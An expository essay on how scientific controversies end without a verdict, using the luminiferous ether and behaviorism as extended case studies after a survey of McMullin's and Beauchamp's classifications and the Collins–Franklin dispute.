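# How scientific disputes end without a verdict

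## What it means for a scientific dispute to end without a verdict

A scientific controversy is a sustained public disagreement that occupies much of a research community. Some controversies end in a verdict, meaning that evidence or argument leads the field to accept an answer to the question as the parties first posed it. Others end without a verdict when the participants die or tire of the dispute, their students take up other work, or the field moves on to a different question.

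Seven disputes show how much these endings vary. Physicists argued over the luminiferous ether, the medium once thought to carry light, and over what quantum mechanics means. Psychologists argued over behaviorism, the programme of studying behavior without appeal to the mind. Biologists argued over group selection, the idea that traits can spread because they benefit groups, and researchers in several sciences argued over nature versus nurture. The other two disputes concern self-replicating nanomachines and whether machines can think.

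### What counts as a controversy

According to Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin held that a controversy exists only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. A lone dissenter whom nobody takes seriously is not enough. McMullin added that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date, and not just an abstract relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. A controversy can therefore end when people stop arguing, even though the logical relation between the hypothesis and a fixed body of evidence stays the same.

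Scientific controversies can be about facts, theories or principles. McMullin thought those about principles were the hardest to settle, because the parties disagree about method or about what kinds of things exist, so they have no shared way of deciding.

The subject of a controversy can also change along the way, so that a field reaches a verdict on one question while the question that helped to start the argument stays open. Dascal, in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, gives the example of the economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who began with Britain's restrictions on corn imports and were soon arguing about profits, the price of labor and whether an economic theory should allow for more than one cause. In geology, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined, partly to explain why similar life forms occur on continents now far apart. About sixty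 years later nearly all geologists accepted a modified version of his theory, but the decisive evidence came from the magnetism of ancient rocks, and the puzzle about life forms remained. In 1971 the paleobiologist George Gaylord Simpson, a former opponent of drift, counted four completely different explanations of the early distribution of marsupials, all based on the new geology and none, in his view, well supported.

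### Two lists of endings

The usual classifications come from *Scientific Controversies*, a 1987 volume edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan. It grew out of a project that involved more than thirty scholars between 1978 and 1982. Dascal reproduces the editors' summaries of the two main classifications.

McMullin distinguishes three ways a scientific dispute can end. In *resolution*, the participants agree on the merits of the case, judging by what they take to be standard epistemic factors (reasons that bear on whether a claim is true). In *closure*, something else stops the argument: state authority, a participant's pride or laziness, or the loss of a place to publish. In *abandonment*, the participants lose interest.

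The philosopher Tom Beauchamp distinguished five senses of closure:

| Beauchamp's term | How the controversy ends | Nearest ending in McMullin's list |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument closure | Someone reaches a correct position, which makes the opposing views incorrect | Resolution |
| Consensus closure | The parties come to agree that one position is best, but not through sound argument, procedure or negotiation | No exact match |
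| Procedural closure | A formal procedure, such as a tribunal's ruling, stops the discussion | Closure |
| Natural death closure | The controversy fades as interest wanes | Abandonment |
| Negotiation closure | The principals accept a settlement that they have deliberately arranged | Closure |

The lists agree most about the two extremes, disputes that end because an argument succeeds and disputes that end because interest fades. Commentators disagree about how to match the categories in between. Dascal pairs McMullin's "closure" with Beauchamp's procedural closure, while Vallverdú pairs it with negotiation. Either match works, because McMullin's category includes almost any ending that reasons did not bring about.

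Writers also use the word "closure" differently. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, applies it to any ending of a controversy, while McMullin applies it only to endings brought about by nonepistemic factors. "The controversy reached closure" therefore implies in McMullin's usage that evidence did not settle the matter, but leaves that question open in Beauchamp's. Beauchamp was looking for a policy for ending moral controversies, which helps to explain his broad usage and his interest in negotiated settlements.

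Beauchamp's sound argument closure requires the winning position to be correct, whereas McMullin's resolution requires only that the participants agree for what they regard as good reasons. A field that accepts a false theory on strong evidence has therefore reached a resolution but not a sound argument closure. The definition of "verdict" above follows McMullin, because historians can find out why a field accepted an answer but are in no special position to certify that the answer is true.

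The dispute over saccharin ended more than once, for reasons that had little to do with the scientific arguments. Vallverdú recounts that European governments that had banned the sweetener allowed it during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and banned it again between the wars. An official ruling does not always end a dispute among scientists either. In 1862 the French Academy ruled for Louis Pasteur against Félix Pouchet on whether life could arise from non-living matter, but the controversy continued for many years.

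### Are verdicts social too?

Many sociologists of science reject the sharp distinction between disputes ended by evidence and disputes ended by social forces. Their best-known argument comes from Harry Collins, who began fieldwork among gravitational wave physicists in 1972. Gravitational waves are faint disturbances that accelerating masses send out, according to Einstein's general theory of relativity. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with a large metal bar. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing.

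Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates the difficulty, which he calls the experimenter's regress. A negative result counts against Weber only if the second detector worked. Experimental skill is partly tacit, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done the experiment properly is to look at the result, but the physicists disagreed about what the result should be. The argument over whose experiments were competent could in principle have gone on for ever. Collins holds that it stopped because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments to discount.

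Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thought that Weber's claim was defeated by evidence in the ordinary way, as negative results accumulated until rejecting it was rational. Franklin and Collins (2016) review the dispute together in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*. Collins points out that other practitioners had criticized all but one of the six attempted replications. Many of Weber's critics believed that he had kept changing his threshold and method of analysis until a peak appeared, though the version Collins quotes is not an eyewitness account. Collins attributes Weber's defeat mainly to one critic, Richard Garwin, but one detail in the proceedings of a 1974 conference favors Franklin. The panel discussion on gravitational waves runs to 56 pages, and one speaker's account of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page.

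Franklin's more general reply is that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal and checking that it registers. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin holds that calibration can validate a result independently of its interpretation, while Collins holds that it cannot do so alone. Franklin also uses one of Collins's own examples against him, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. A scientist had great trouble building copies of a certain laser, but nobody doubted whether a given copy worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete. The regress arises only when there is no such independent sign of success, and Franklin argues that the gravitational wave case is unusual in lacking one.

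Collins also weakened his position. By 1981 he had concluded that he could not prove the physical world to be a social construct, and he kept only the methodological rule that sociologists may not explain scientists' belief in something by saying it is true. In September 2015 a new generation of detectors picked up a gravitational wave, and Collins decided within days that it was real. A post on the history-of-science blog Shells and Pebbles called the detection a serious blow to the stronger versions of social constructivism. Collins replies that sociologists still have to explain why nobody in the mainstream doubts this claim, after about half a dozen claims between Weber's and this one had failed.

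The regress explains well why a run of negative results need not end an argument at once. It is a much weaker reason to think that evidence played no part in how the argument eventually ended. An outcome shaped partly by social factors is still a verdict if evidence or argument was among the reasons the field accepted it.

### Exhaustion, loss of interest and reframing

McMullin's "abandonment" and Beauchamp's "natural death" cover endings that are worth keeping apart.

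*Exhaustion* is an ending in which the parties are still interested but have run out of new arguments, experiments or participants. For example, two schools of paleontologists might still disagree about the only known skull of a species after measuring it in every way they can think of. Disputes ended by death also belong here, though Vallverdú classes them as abandonment and cites the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi. That example is awkward because, although death ended the quarrel, the evidence led the field to side with Cajal.

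A dispute ends through *loss of interest* when researchers move to other work and leave the question unanswered. For instance, a laboratory may stop studying an unexplained effect in one material because a newer material attracts the grants and students.

A dispute ends by *reframing* when a different question, which the field finds easier to study or better posed, replaces the original. Early on, for example, Franklin and Collins insulted each other over whether social factors help determine what scientists accept. They now write that nobody can still believe such factors play no part, and they argue instead about historical method and what particular physicists intended.

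In 1987 the sociologist Wiebe Bijker described something close to reframing. He said a controversy can close when people decide they posed the problem badly and redefine it. Vallverdú thinks this idea is useful only in limited and very specialized controversies. Reframing as used here is broader, since a field may drop a good question just because another is easier to work on. It takes a separate argument to show whether the old question was also a *dissolved question*, one that left nothing to answer because it rested on a false assumption or an ambiguity.

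### Why evidence may fail to decide

Sometimes the rival theories are *empirically equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same outcome for every experiment under consideration. Newton's mechanics provides a standard example. Suppose one physicist holds that the universe as a whole is at rest and another that all of it drifts at a constant velocity *v*. The drift changes every position *x* to *x* + *vt*, where *t* is time. It does not affect the distance between two bodies, *x*₁ − *x*₂, because the *vt* terms cancel, and it does not affect accelerations because *v* is constant. The two physicists therefore cannot find out which of them is right by measuring distances, accelerations or forces.

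Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, warns against confusing this with *data equivalence*, where two theories fit the observations made so far. Every accepted theory has a data-equivalent rival, but Worrall sees no reason to regard the rival as equally well supported. The distinction matters for a stalled dispute because better evidence can sometimes resolve it. For example, children who play more violent video games may also be more aggressive in the playground. That correlation would fit three explanations: the games cause the aggression, the aggression leads children to the games, or neglect at home causes both. A better study could distinguish between these explanations, but no study could decide between the two physicists. Some philosophers and sociologists go further and argue that evidence never singles out one theory, so agreement in mature science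 must have social causes. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, answers that this argument relies on an impoverished account of how scientists reason from evidence.

Two theories are *formally equivalent* when mathematicians can translate each into the other and both yield the same total result. A company's sales offer a simple analogy. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the sales of product *j* in region *i*. One accountant totals each region and adds up the regions, and another totals each product and adds up the products:

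Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ

The two accountants' grand totals must match, so no sales figure can show that one is right and the other wrong. They can still disagree about whether the regional managers or the product designers deserve credit for a good year, and the equation can't settle that disagreement.

A *verbal dispute* is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word in different senses. Two doctors may argue over whether a patient has recovered when one means that the symptoms have gone and the other that the infection has. They agree about every test result, so another test will not settle the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed detecting such disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains.

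Finally, a deciding experiment may be possible in principle but cost more than anyone will pay. The instrument that detected gravitational waves in 2015 had to measure changes of one ten-thousandth the diameter of a proton in the length of a four-kilometer arm, and many scientists had said it would never work. The sociologist Bruno Latour argued that controversies close when the intellectual and financial burden of keeping them open becomes too great for the dissenters.

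Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. Money and better instruments can remove the last one, and new data can distinguish between theories that both fit the old data. But no measurement will settle a verbal dispute or overturn a proof that two theories are formally equivalent.

### Three questions for each case

When a dispute ends, the field may have answered the original question, dissolved it, replaced it or dropped it. The continental drift case shows that a famous victory on a related question is not evidence of which of these happened.

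A scientific dispute may end because the leading opponents changed their minds, or because they retired and their students chose other problems. The number of papers can fall in either case, so finding out who stopped arguing and why requires looking at what the participants wrote and did.

A question *returns* when people take it up again after thinking it closed, usually because of new evidence or a new use for the answer. A return suggests that the dispute had ended without a verdict, though fields sometimes reopen verdicts when the evidence changes. It is harder to interpret a question that hasn't returned, because it may have stayed closed only because no one had a reason to ask it.

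## Why physics stopped needing the luminiferous ether

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the luminiferous ether. René Descartes had introduced an ether in 1644 to carry forces between bodies that do not touch. According to Knowino's *Ether (physics)*, the idea became especially prominent in the nineteenth century, when Thomas Young and Augustin-Jean Fresnel revived the theory that light is a wave. Sound needs air and ripples need water, so light seemed to need a medium too, one that filled all of space. *The Principle of Relativity* quotes Lord Kelvin's 1893 reference to "one ether for light, heat, electricity, magnetism".

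The ether also gave physicists a standard of rest. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second relative to the air, so a person moving through still air measures different speeds for sound coming from ahead and from behind. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a single speed, about 300,000 kilometers per second, and physicists took this to be its speed relative to the ether. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so light should seem slightly faster in some directions than in others, unless the Earth drags the nearby ether along with it.

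Fresnel held that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, which is partly dragged along only inside transparent materials such as water. George Stokes held that the ether at the Earth's surface moves with the planet. They disagreed about how the ether moves, but both assumed it existed.

### The experiment of 1887

Michelson and Morley tested Fresnel's theory of a stationary ether in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*. A glass plate split a beam of light in two, and mirrors sent the two halves out and back along paths at right angles. The halves formed interference fringes where they met again, bright and dark bands that shift if one half starts to arrive later than before.

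Let *L* be the length of each path, *c* the speed of light and *v* the Earth's speed through the ether. On the path that lies along the Earth's motion, the light chases a retreating mirror and then returns to meet an advancing one:

*t*(along) = *L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) = (2*L*/*c*) × 1/(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

On the crosswise path the mirrors move sideways while the light is in flight, so the light follows two slanted lines. By Pythagoras's theorem:

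*t*(across) = (2*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The trip along the motion takes slightly longer, and the delay amounts to an extra distance of about *Lv*²/*c*². Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the two paths and reverses the difference, so the total change is 2*Lv*²/*c*². Dividing by the wavelength λ gives the expected shift in fringes:

shift = 2*Lv*²/(λ*c*²)

In the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, repeated reflections lengthened the light path in each arm, *L*, to about 11 meters, or 2 × 10⁷ wavelengths of yellow light. Earth's orbital speed, *v*, is about 30 km/s and the speed of light, *c*, is about 300,000 km/s, so *v*/*c* is 10⁻⁴ and *v*²/*c*² is 10⁻⁸. The expected shift when the apparatus was turned 90 degrees was therefore 2 × (2 × 10⁷) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.4 of a fringe.

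Michelson had tried the experiment in 1881 with a shorter path. He overlooked the slant of the crosswise beam, and correcting for this reduced the expected shift to 0.04 of a fringe, too close to the experimental error to settle anything. In 1887 he and Morley mounted the mirrors on a stone slab 1.5 meters square, floating on mercury so that it could turn without bending. They took readings at sixteen marks as the slab turned once every six minutes.

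The observed shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 fringe, and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift is proportional to the square of the Earth's speed through the ether, that speed was certainly less than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed, and probably less than a sixth.

Michelson and Morley concluded that Fresnel's account was wrong, but not that there was no ether. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already shown that the assumptions of Stokes's account contradicted each other. Michelson and Morley also noted two other possible explanations for their result. The motion of the whole solar system might have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion by chance that July, so they planned to repeat the measurement every three months. The ether might also slip past more freely at the top of a mountain.

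### How Lorentz made the ether undetectable

Lorentz kept the stationary ether and changed what happens to objects moving through it. Lorentz (1904), in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with any Velocity*, recalled that Michelson's negative result had led both him and the Irish physicist George FitzGerald to the idea that motion through the ether slightly alters the dimensions of solid bodies. Suppose that the arm lying along the motion shrinks from *L* to *L*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The travel time along it becomes

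(2*L*/*c*) × √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)/(1 − *v*²/*c*²) = (2*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

which is exactly the crosswise time, so the fringes do not move. An 11-meter arm has to shrink by only about 55 nanometers, a tenth of a wavelength. A ruler laid beside the arm would not reveal the change, because the ruler would shrink in the same proportion.

Lorentz had a physical reason for proposing that bodies contract as they move through the ether. As Giovanelli (2017) explains in *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*, Lorentz thought the forces holding molecules together are electromagnetic, so motion through the ether would affect them. But contraction alone did not account for all the experimental results. It might be expected to make a moving transparent body split light into two rays, and Lorentz reported that Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace had looked for this effect without finding it.

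He also needed a second notion of time. In *Simplified Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Systems*, a paper of 1899, Lorentz distinguished the "universal time" *t* from a "local time" whose starting instant depends on the place. Leaving out very small corrections, local time at a distance *x* along the direction of motion is

*t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*²

Lorentz at first used this quantity as a mathematical aid. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré realized that it is what clocks would show if moving observers set them by light signals. Suppose two clocks on the Earth are a distance *x* apart, one ahead of the other. A signal takes *x*/(*c* − *v*) to reach the front clock and *x*/(*c* + *v*) to come back. Observers who believe they are at rest assume that each leg takes half the round trip, so they set the front clock behind the true time by

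½[*x*/(*c* − *v*) − *x*/(*c* + *v*)] = *vx*/(*c*² − *v*²) ≈ *vx*/*c*²

For clocks 300 kilometers apart, the error is a ten-millionth of a second, just large enough to hide the difference in the speed of light between the two directions. Wikipedia's *Lorentz ether theory* dates Lorentz's own use of this interpretation to 1906.

Contraction, local time and a matching slowdown of moving clocks together give the equations now called the Lorentz transformation:

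*x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Maxwell's equations for empty space keep the same form when *x*′ and *t*′ replace *x* and *t*, a property called Lorentz invariance. To be sure that no experiment would reveal the Earth's motion, Lorentz had to assume that the laws governing matter have this property too.

Balashov and Janssen show in *Presentism and Relativity* that contracting rods and slowing clocks would not be enough to hide motion through the ether. If bullets still obeyed Newton's mechanics, observers could set their clocks with bullets from identical guns instead of light signals. The bullets would travel at equal speeds in both directions relative to the guns, so they would give the true time, while light would give the local time. The difference would reveal the observers' motion through the ether. That motion would stay undetectable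 only if bullets, and everything else, obeyed Lorentz invariant laws.

### Einstein's two postulates

Einstein (1905) reached the same equations without any theory of how matter behaves in an ether. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and that light in empty space travels at *c* however its source moves. He later recalled that he had known Lorentz's 1895 work but none of Lorentz's later work, according to the notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*.

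A modern derivation is shorter than Einstein's. Suppose one observer moves at speed *v* relative to another. Neither has a special status, so the equations that convert one observer's coordinates into the other's must have the same form in both directions, with the sign of *v* reversed:

*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*) and *x* = γ(*x*′ + *vt*′)

Here γ is an unknown factor. A flash of light leaves the point where the observers pass. Both must find that it travels at *c*, so *x* = *ct* and *x*′ = *ct*′. Putting these into the two equations gives *ct*′ = γ(*c* − *v*)*t* and *ct* = γ(*c* + *v*)*t*′. Multiplying these and cancelling *tt*′ leaves *c*² = γ²(*c*² − *v*²), so γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Solving the original pair for *t*′ gives *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), which is Lorentz's equation.

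Lorentz and Einstein had the same equations but understood them differently. For Lorentz, *t* was the true time and *t*′ was the time shown by the clocks of moving observers who wrongly believed they were at rest. For Einstein, both times had the same standing, and two events that are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another. His theory did not need a frame at absolute rest. Einstein wrote that the ether would prove "superfluous", which is a weaker claim than that it does not exist.

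### Choosing between theories that predict the same results

Lorentz's completed theory and Einstein's are empirically equivalent, so no experiment could favor one over the other. Experimenters could still test incomplete versions of Lorentz's theory. Thorndike (1930), in *An Experimental Test of Einstein's Time Transformation Equation*, pointed out that the existing tests fitted relativity no better than a theory with length contraction and universal time. In that theory, the time light takes to make a round trip still depends on the apparatus's speed through the ether, so an interferometer with arms of unequal length should show a fringe shift as the Earth's speed changes over the day and the year. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Thorndike reported no such shift. Their result counted against contraction without slowed clocks, but Lorentz's completed theory predicts it as well as Einstein's does.

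*Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) attributes the preference for Einstein's theory to conceptual economy, parsimony and explanatory power. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) calls Poincaré's version less economical than Einstein's because, like Lorentz's, it keeps an undetectable ether and a distinction between true and local time. Yet in a passage quoted by Michelson and Morley, Lorentz had once advised physicists to find out by experiment whether the ether moves, and not to be guided by how simple or probable each hypothesis seems. He continued to believe in a frame at rest until he died in 1928.

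Einstein's approach was also easier to extend. Lorentz had tied the contraction to a theory of molecular forces, and the physics of matter was about to change. Balashov and Janssen say that Einstein chose his postulates partly because he expected them to survive the coming quantum revolution. A physicist could require any new law to be Lorentz invariant without first knowing what matter is made of. Even so, the change took decades, and *Toward a Rethinking of the Relativity Revolution* dates the final triumph of Einstein's approach to the early 1930s.

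The historian of science Michel Janssen has given the most developed argument that the physicists chose well. Janssen (2002) argues in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* that the Lorentz invariance of all the laws of fields and matter is an unexplained coincidence in Lorentz's theory. In relativity, this shared property has a common cause, the structure of space and time. Similarly, if every clock in a town is seven minutes slow, a faulty time signal is a better explanation than a separate fault in each clock.

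Janssen and the philosopher Yuri Balashov also compare length contraction with ordinary geometry. When a man with a long nose turns his head, the nose in his silhouette grows and then shrinks, and nobody looks for a force that compresses it. On their view, length contraction is likewise just how objects behave in space-time. They consider the argument as strong as the one for Darwinian evolution over special creation, but concede that the requirements of quantum mechanics might still outweigh it.

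Defenders of a Lorentzian reading have answered in different ways. The philosopher William Lane Craig argues in *The vindication of Lorentz* that if only the present exists, there must be a fact about what is happening on Pluto now, and therefore a privileged frame that fixes it. This argument will persuade only people who already accept his view of time. Craig Callender, a philosopher of physics, regards the Lorentzian theory as a natural extension of what physicists already knew about Maxwell's equations rather than a desperate attempt to save absolute simultaneity. He thinks the main worry about the theory is the one Janssen raises, that the symmetries of the laws do not match those of space and time.

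Another reply is that the structure of space-time may not fully explain the agreement between rods and light. According to Giovanelli, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in the 1920s that this agreement needs explaining in Einstein's theory as well, and that the explanation must come from a theory of what rods and clocks are made of. But this objection does little to support the ether, because a theory of matter can be Lorentz invariant without including a frame at rest.

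*Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?* suggests that much of the disagreement is verbal, because "space" and "time" refer to different features of the world in Lorentz's theory and in special relativity, and the two theories agree about both sets of features. This explains some apparent contradictions, such as their different answers for the length of a moving rod. But Lorentz also believed that one frame really is at rest, and someone who denies this still disagrees with him after both have defined their words.

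### The holdouts

The British physicist Oliver Lodge had helped create the difficulty that Lorentz solved. In the 1890s he passed light between rapidly spinning steel disks to see whether moving matter drags the ether along, and found no drag. He nevertheless defended the ether in popular books and lectures until shortly before his death in 1940. He relied mainly on the conviction that waves and forces must have something to travel through.

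Early in the twentieth century, Dayton Miller, of the Case School of Applied Science in Cleveland, repeated the 1887 experiment with Morley and again found no sign of the expected drift. In the 1920s he took a larger interferometer up Mount Wilson in California and made his main measurements in four different seasons, which tested both loopholes noted in 1887. In 1925 he announced a drift of about 10 kilometers per second.

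Physicists took Miller seriously. The science writer Edwin Slosson (1925) sent Einstein advance proofs of Miller's paper and told him that it had made a deep impression on the National Academy of Sciences. Einstein asked for more details. In a letter cited in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he told the physicist Robert Millikan that Miller's results must come from errors, since otherwise relativity "collapses like a house of cards".

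According to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Miller Rebuttal*, others then repeated the measurement, including Auguste Piccard in Brussels. Between 1926 and 1930 nobody found an effect like Miller's, and by the early 1930s most physicists had stopped worrying about his result, though they still could not say what had gone wrong on Mount Wilson.

In 1955 Robert Shankland and three colleagues reanalysed Miller's records and attributed the fringe shifts to changes in temperature. Most physicists accepted this explanation, but a few dissenters have pointed to weaknesses in it. Shankland's team had also written that chance fluctuations alone could not account for the regular shifts. *Old and new ether-drift experiments* compares the team's average amplitude of 0.044 of a fringe with the 0.56 expected in Miller's instrument at 30 kilometers per second, and calculates a drift of 30 × √(0.044/0.56),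 or about 8.4 kilometers per second. *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013) notes that the four seasonal averages lie close together, between 0.038 and 0.049, and finds the same drift speed in Michelson and Morley's data.

Roberts, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, explains Miller's result better than the 1955 analysis did. In a typical run of twenty turns, the fringes wandered by about six fringe widths, roughly a hundred times the signal Miller extracted. Miller corrected for this by assuming that the fringes drifted steadily during each turn, but they strayed from a steady drift by as much as half a fringe. He then averaged the turns, which removed the slowest variations, and the slowest one left was a wave that repeated every half turn. Because the wandering was strongest at slow rates, the leftover noise looked like this half-turn wave. An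 ether wind would produce the same pattern, since the apparatus is equivalent to itself after turning 180 degrees.

Roberts analysed 67 of Miller's runs and set aside 14 in which the instrument was too unstable. In the other 53, a model of the instrument's drift, with no ether signal, reproduced every reading. Both Miller's readings and the model moved in steps of a tenth of a fringe, which made a perfect fit easier to get. Allowing for the uncertainty, Roberts puts the Earth's speed through the ether below 6 kilometers per second with 90 percent confidence. Michelson and Morley had processed their data in much the same way, so the agreement between the two experiments is weak evidence of an ether wind.

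Miller's case did end because of evidence, but most of it came from other people's instruments. Physicists had good reason to reject his result decades before anyone could explain it in detail.

### Later ethers and tests of a preferred frame

Some physicists kept using the word "ether" after the theory was abandoned. In a 1920 lecture at Leiden, Einstein said that general relativity, his theory of gravity, gives space physical properties, and that such a space could be called an ether. He added that this ether should not be thought of as having parts that move. Paul Dirac went further in a 1951 article, *Is there an Æther?* The usual objection assumes that an ether has a definite velocity at each point, which would single out a direction. Dirac suggested that quantum mechanics could leave the velocity uncertain, so that no direction stands out.

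Physicists have since built theories in which a preferred frame has measurable effects. Ted Jacobson and David Mattingly proposed one of these, now called Einstein–aether theory, in *Gravity with a Dynamical Preferred Frame* (2001). The theory adds to general relativity a field that picks out a state of rest at every point and responds to the matter around it. Gravitational waves could then travel at a different speed from light. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years, which ruled out most of the possible differences in speed.

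Laboratory tests have also become far more sensitive than Michelson's. Moritz Nagel and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10⁻¹⁸*, compared the frequencies of two sapphire resonators on a rotating platform. They found no directional difference larger than about two parts in 10¹⁸, whereas Fresnel's stationary ether should have produced an effect of roughly one part in 10⁸. *Results of a one-way experiment to test the isotropy of the speed* (2013) reports a search that found no significant daily changes in light travelling in one direction only.

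Lorentz's ether theory predicts a null result in every one of these tests, so greater precision cannot count against it. Experiments have shown that the Earth's motion does not produce the ether wind that Fresnel's theory implied. Physicists stopped trying to choose between Fresnel's resting ether and Stokes's moving one when they came to treat the electromagnetic field as needing no medium. They dropped the question of whether some undetectable frame is at rest without answering it, because no prediction depended on it.

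## How psychologists left behaviorism

Behaviorism, the movement to study behavior rather than the mind, was strongest in the United States between about 1920 and 1960. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied consciousness through introspection, in which people observe and report their own experience. In 1913 John B. Watson, who coined the word "behaviorism", called for a purely objective psychology. From the late 1950s fewer and fewer psychologists called themselves behaviorists. Many took up cognitive psychology, which explains behavior by how people and animals take in, store and use information.

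"Behaviorism" was a name for several claims that did not all fail together, whereas the ether that physicists gave up was a single assumption. The familiar story is that experiments refuted behaviorism and a "cognitive revolution" replaced it, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* calls the history that many cognitive psychologists seem to believe a caricature.

### Several claims under one name

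*The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020) lists three principles that most behaviorists shared: psychology should be a natural science, it should study behavior instead of mental phenomena, and it should use only publicly available evidence, which excludes introspection. These rules about method do not imply any particular account of how animals learn, and behaviorists disagreed sharply about that.

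Clark Hull, at Yale, held that animals learn habits, which are links between a stimulus and a response. Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. In Hull's theory, the food strengthens the link between the tone and the lever press by reducing the rat's hunger. Hull thought words like "purpose" tempted psychologists to treat animals as little people, and he advised psychologists to imagine the animal as a robot (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*).

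Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, also wanted objective evidence, but he thought rats learn the layout of their surroundings and come to expect food in a certain place. A rat with this knowledge could take a shortcut it had never practiced.

Staddon notes that Hull and Tolman both looked for the mechanisms underlying behavior. B. F. Skinner, in his radical behaviorism, mainly wanted laws connecting behavior with its consequences. He treated private events, such as a toothache or a silent thought, as more behavior to explain, not as mental causes.

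According to *The Birth of Psychological Behaviorism*, social and institutional ties held behaviorism together more than shared ideas did. An experiment could therefore damage one behaviorist's theory while supporting another's. The best-known case, latent learning, began as an argument between behaviorists.

### What rats learn without a reward

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions, one run a day. One group always found food at the end, and another never did. The third group found food only from day 11 onward. Because the food came at the end of the run, it could not affect their choices until day 12.

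Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had been fed every day. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group later did better than those rats, and that even the rats that never found food improved somewhat. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had already learned the maze's layout but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning because it does not show in behavior at the time.

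The result was hard to reconcile with Hull's theory as he published it in 1943. In that version, a larger reward built a stronger habit, but the habit still grew gradually over many trials, so one meal should not have erased a difference built up over ten days.

Hull's solution was to separate the strength of a habit from the incentive to act on it. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* lists incentive among the quantities that he placed between stimulus and response. In the revised theory, leaving out several smaller terms,

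tendency to respond = habit × drive × incentive

Suppose that after ten days the unfed rats have a habit of 0.6, a drive of 1 and, because the goal box has always been empty, an incentive of only 0.2. Their tendency to take the correct path is 0.12. If one meal raises the incentive to 1, the tendency jumps to 0.6 overnight, although the habit has not changed. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

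Hull's supporters still had to explain how a habit could form without food. They answered that the rats were rewarded when the experimenter lifted them out at the end of the maze and returned them to their cages. In the revised theory, even a small reward was enough to form a habit, because the size of the reward affected the incentive and not the habit. The rats that never found food improved modestly, which gave this answer some support.

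Tolman's side now needed an experiment in which nothing rewarded the rat. This was hard to arrange because a critic could nearly always point to some small reward, such as escaping from a dead end. Psychologists tried many designs, which one reviewer, Donald Thistlethwaite, had sorted into four types by 1951. Researchers usually designed a new study either to disprove the reinforcement theory or to overturn an earlier disproof.

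The experiments were also poor evidence for Tolman's own theory. Edwin Guthrie, another behaviorist, held that a response becomes attached to a stimulus because the two occur together, with no reward needed. Someone could therefore reject Hull's view of reward and still explain learning by stimulus and response. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman objected that this theory could not explain latent learning either, because the rats learned without making the correct responses appreciably more often. But he never made his alternative precise. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2024) cites a 1954 assessment by Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, who granted that Tolman's experiments were a problem for his rivals but thought his "cognitive map" was closer to a metaphor than a theory.

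Delmore goes further and argues that Tolman never meant the map as a picture inside the rat's head. He reads Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps as part of an old dispute among behaviorists about how far psychology should depend on physiology. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again, which is odd if he thought they had overthrown behaviorism. *Ambivalent Tolman* agrees that reading him as an early cognitive psychologist is anachronistic, but finds passages in his work that invited that reading.

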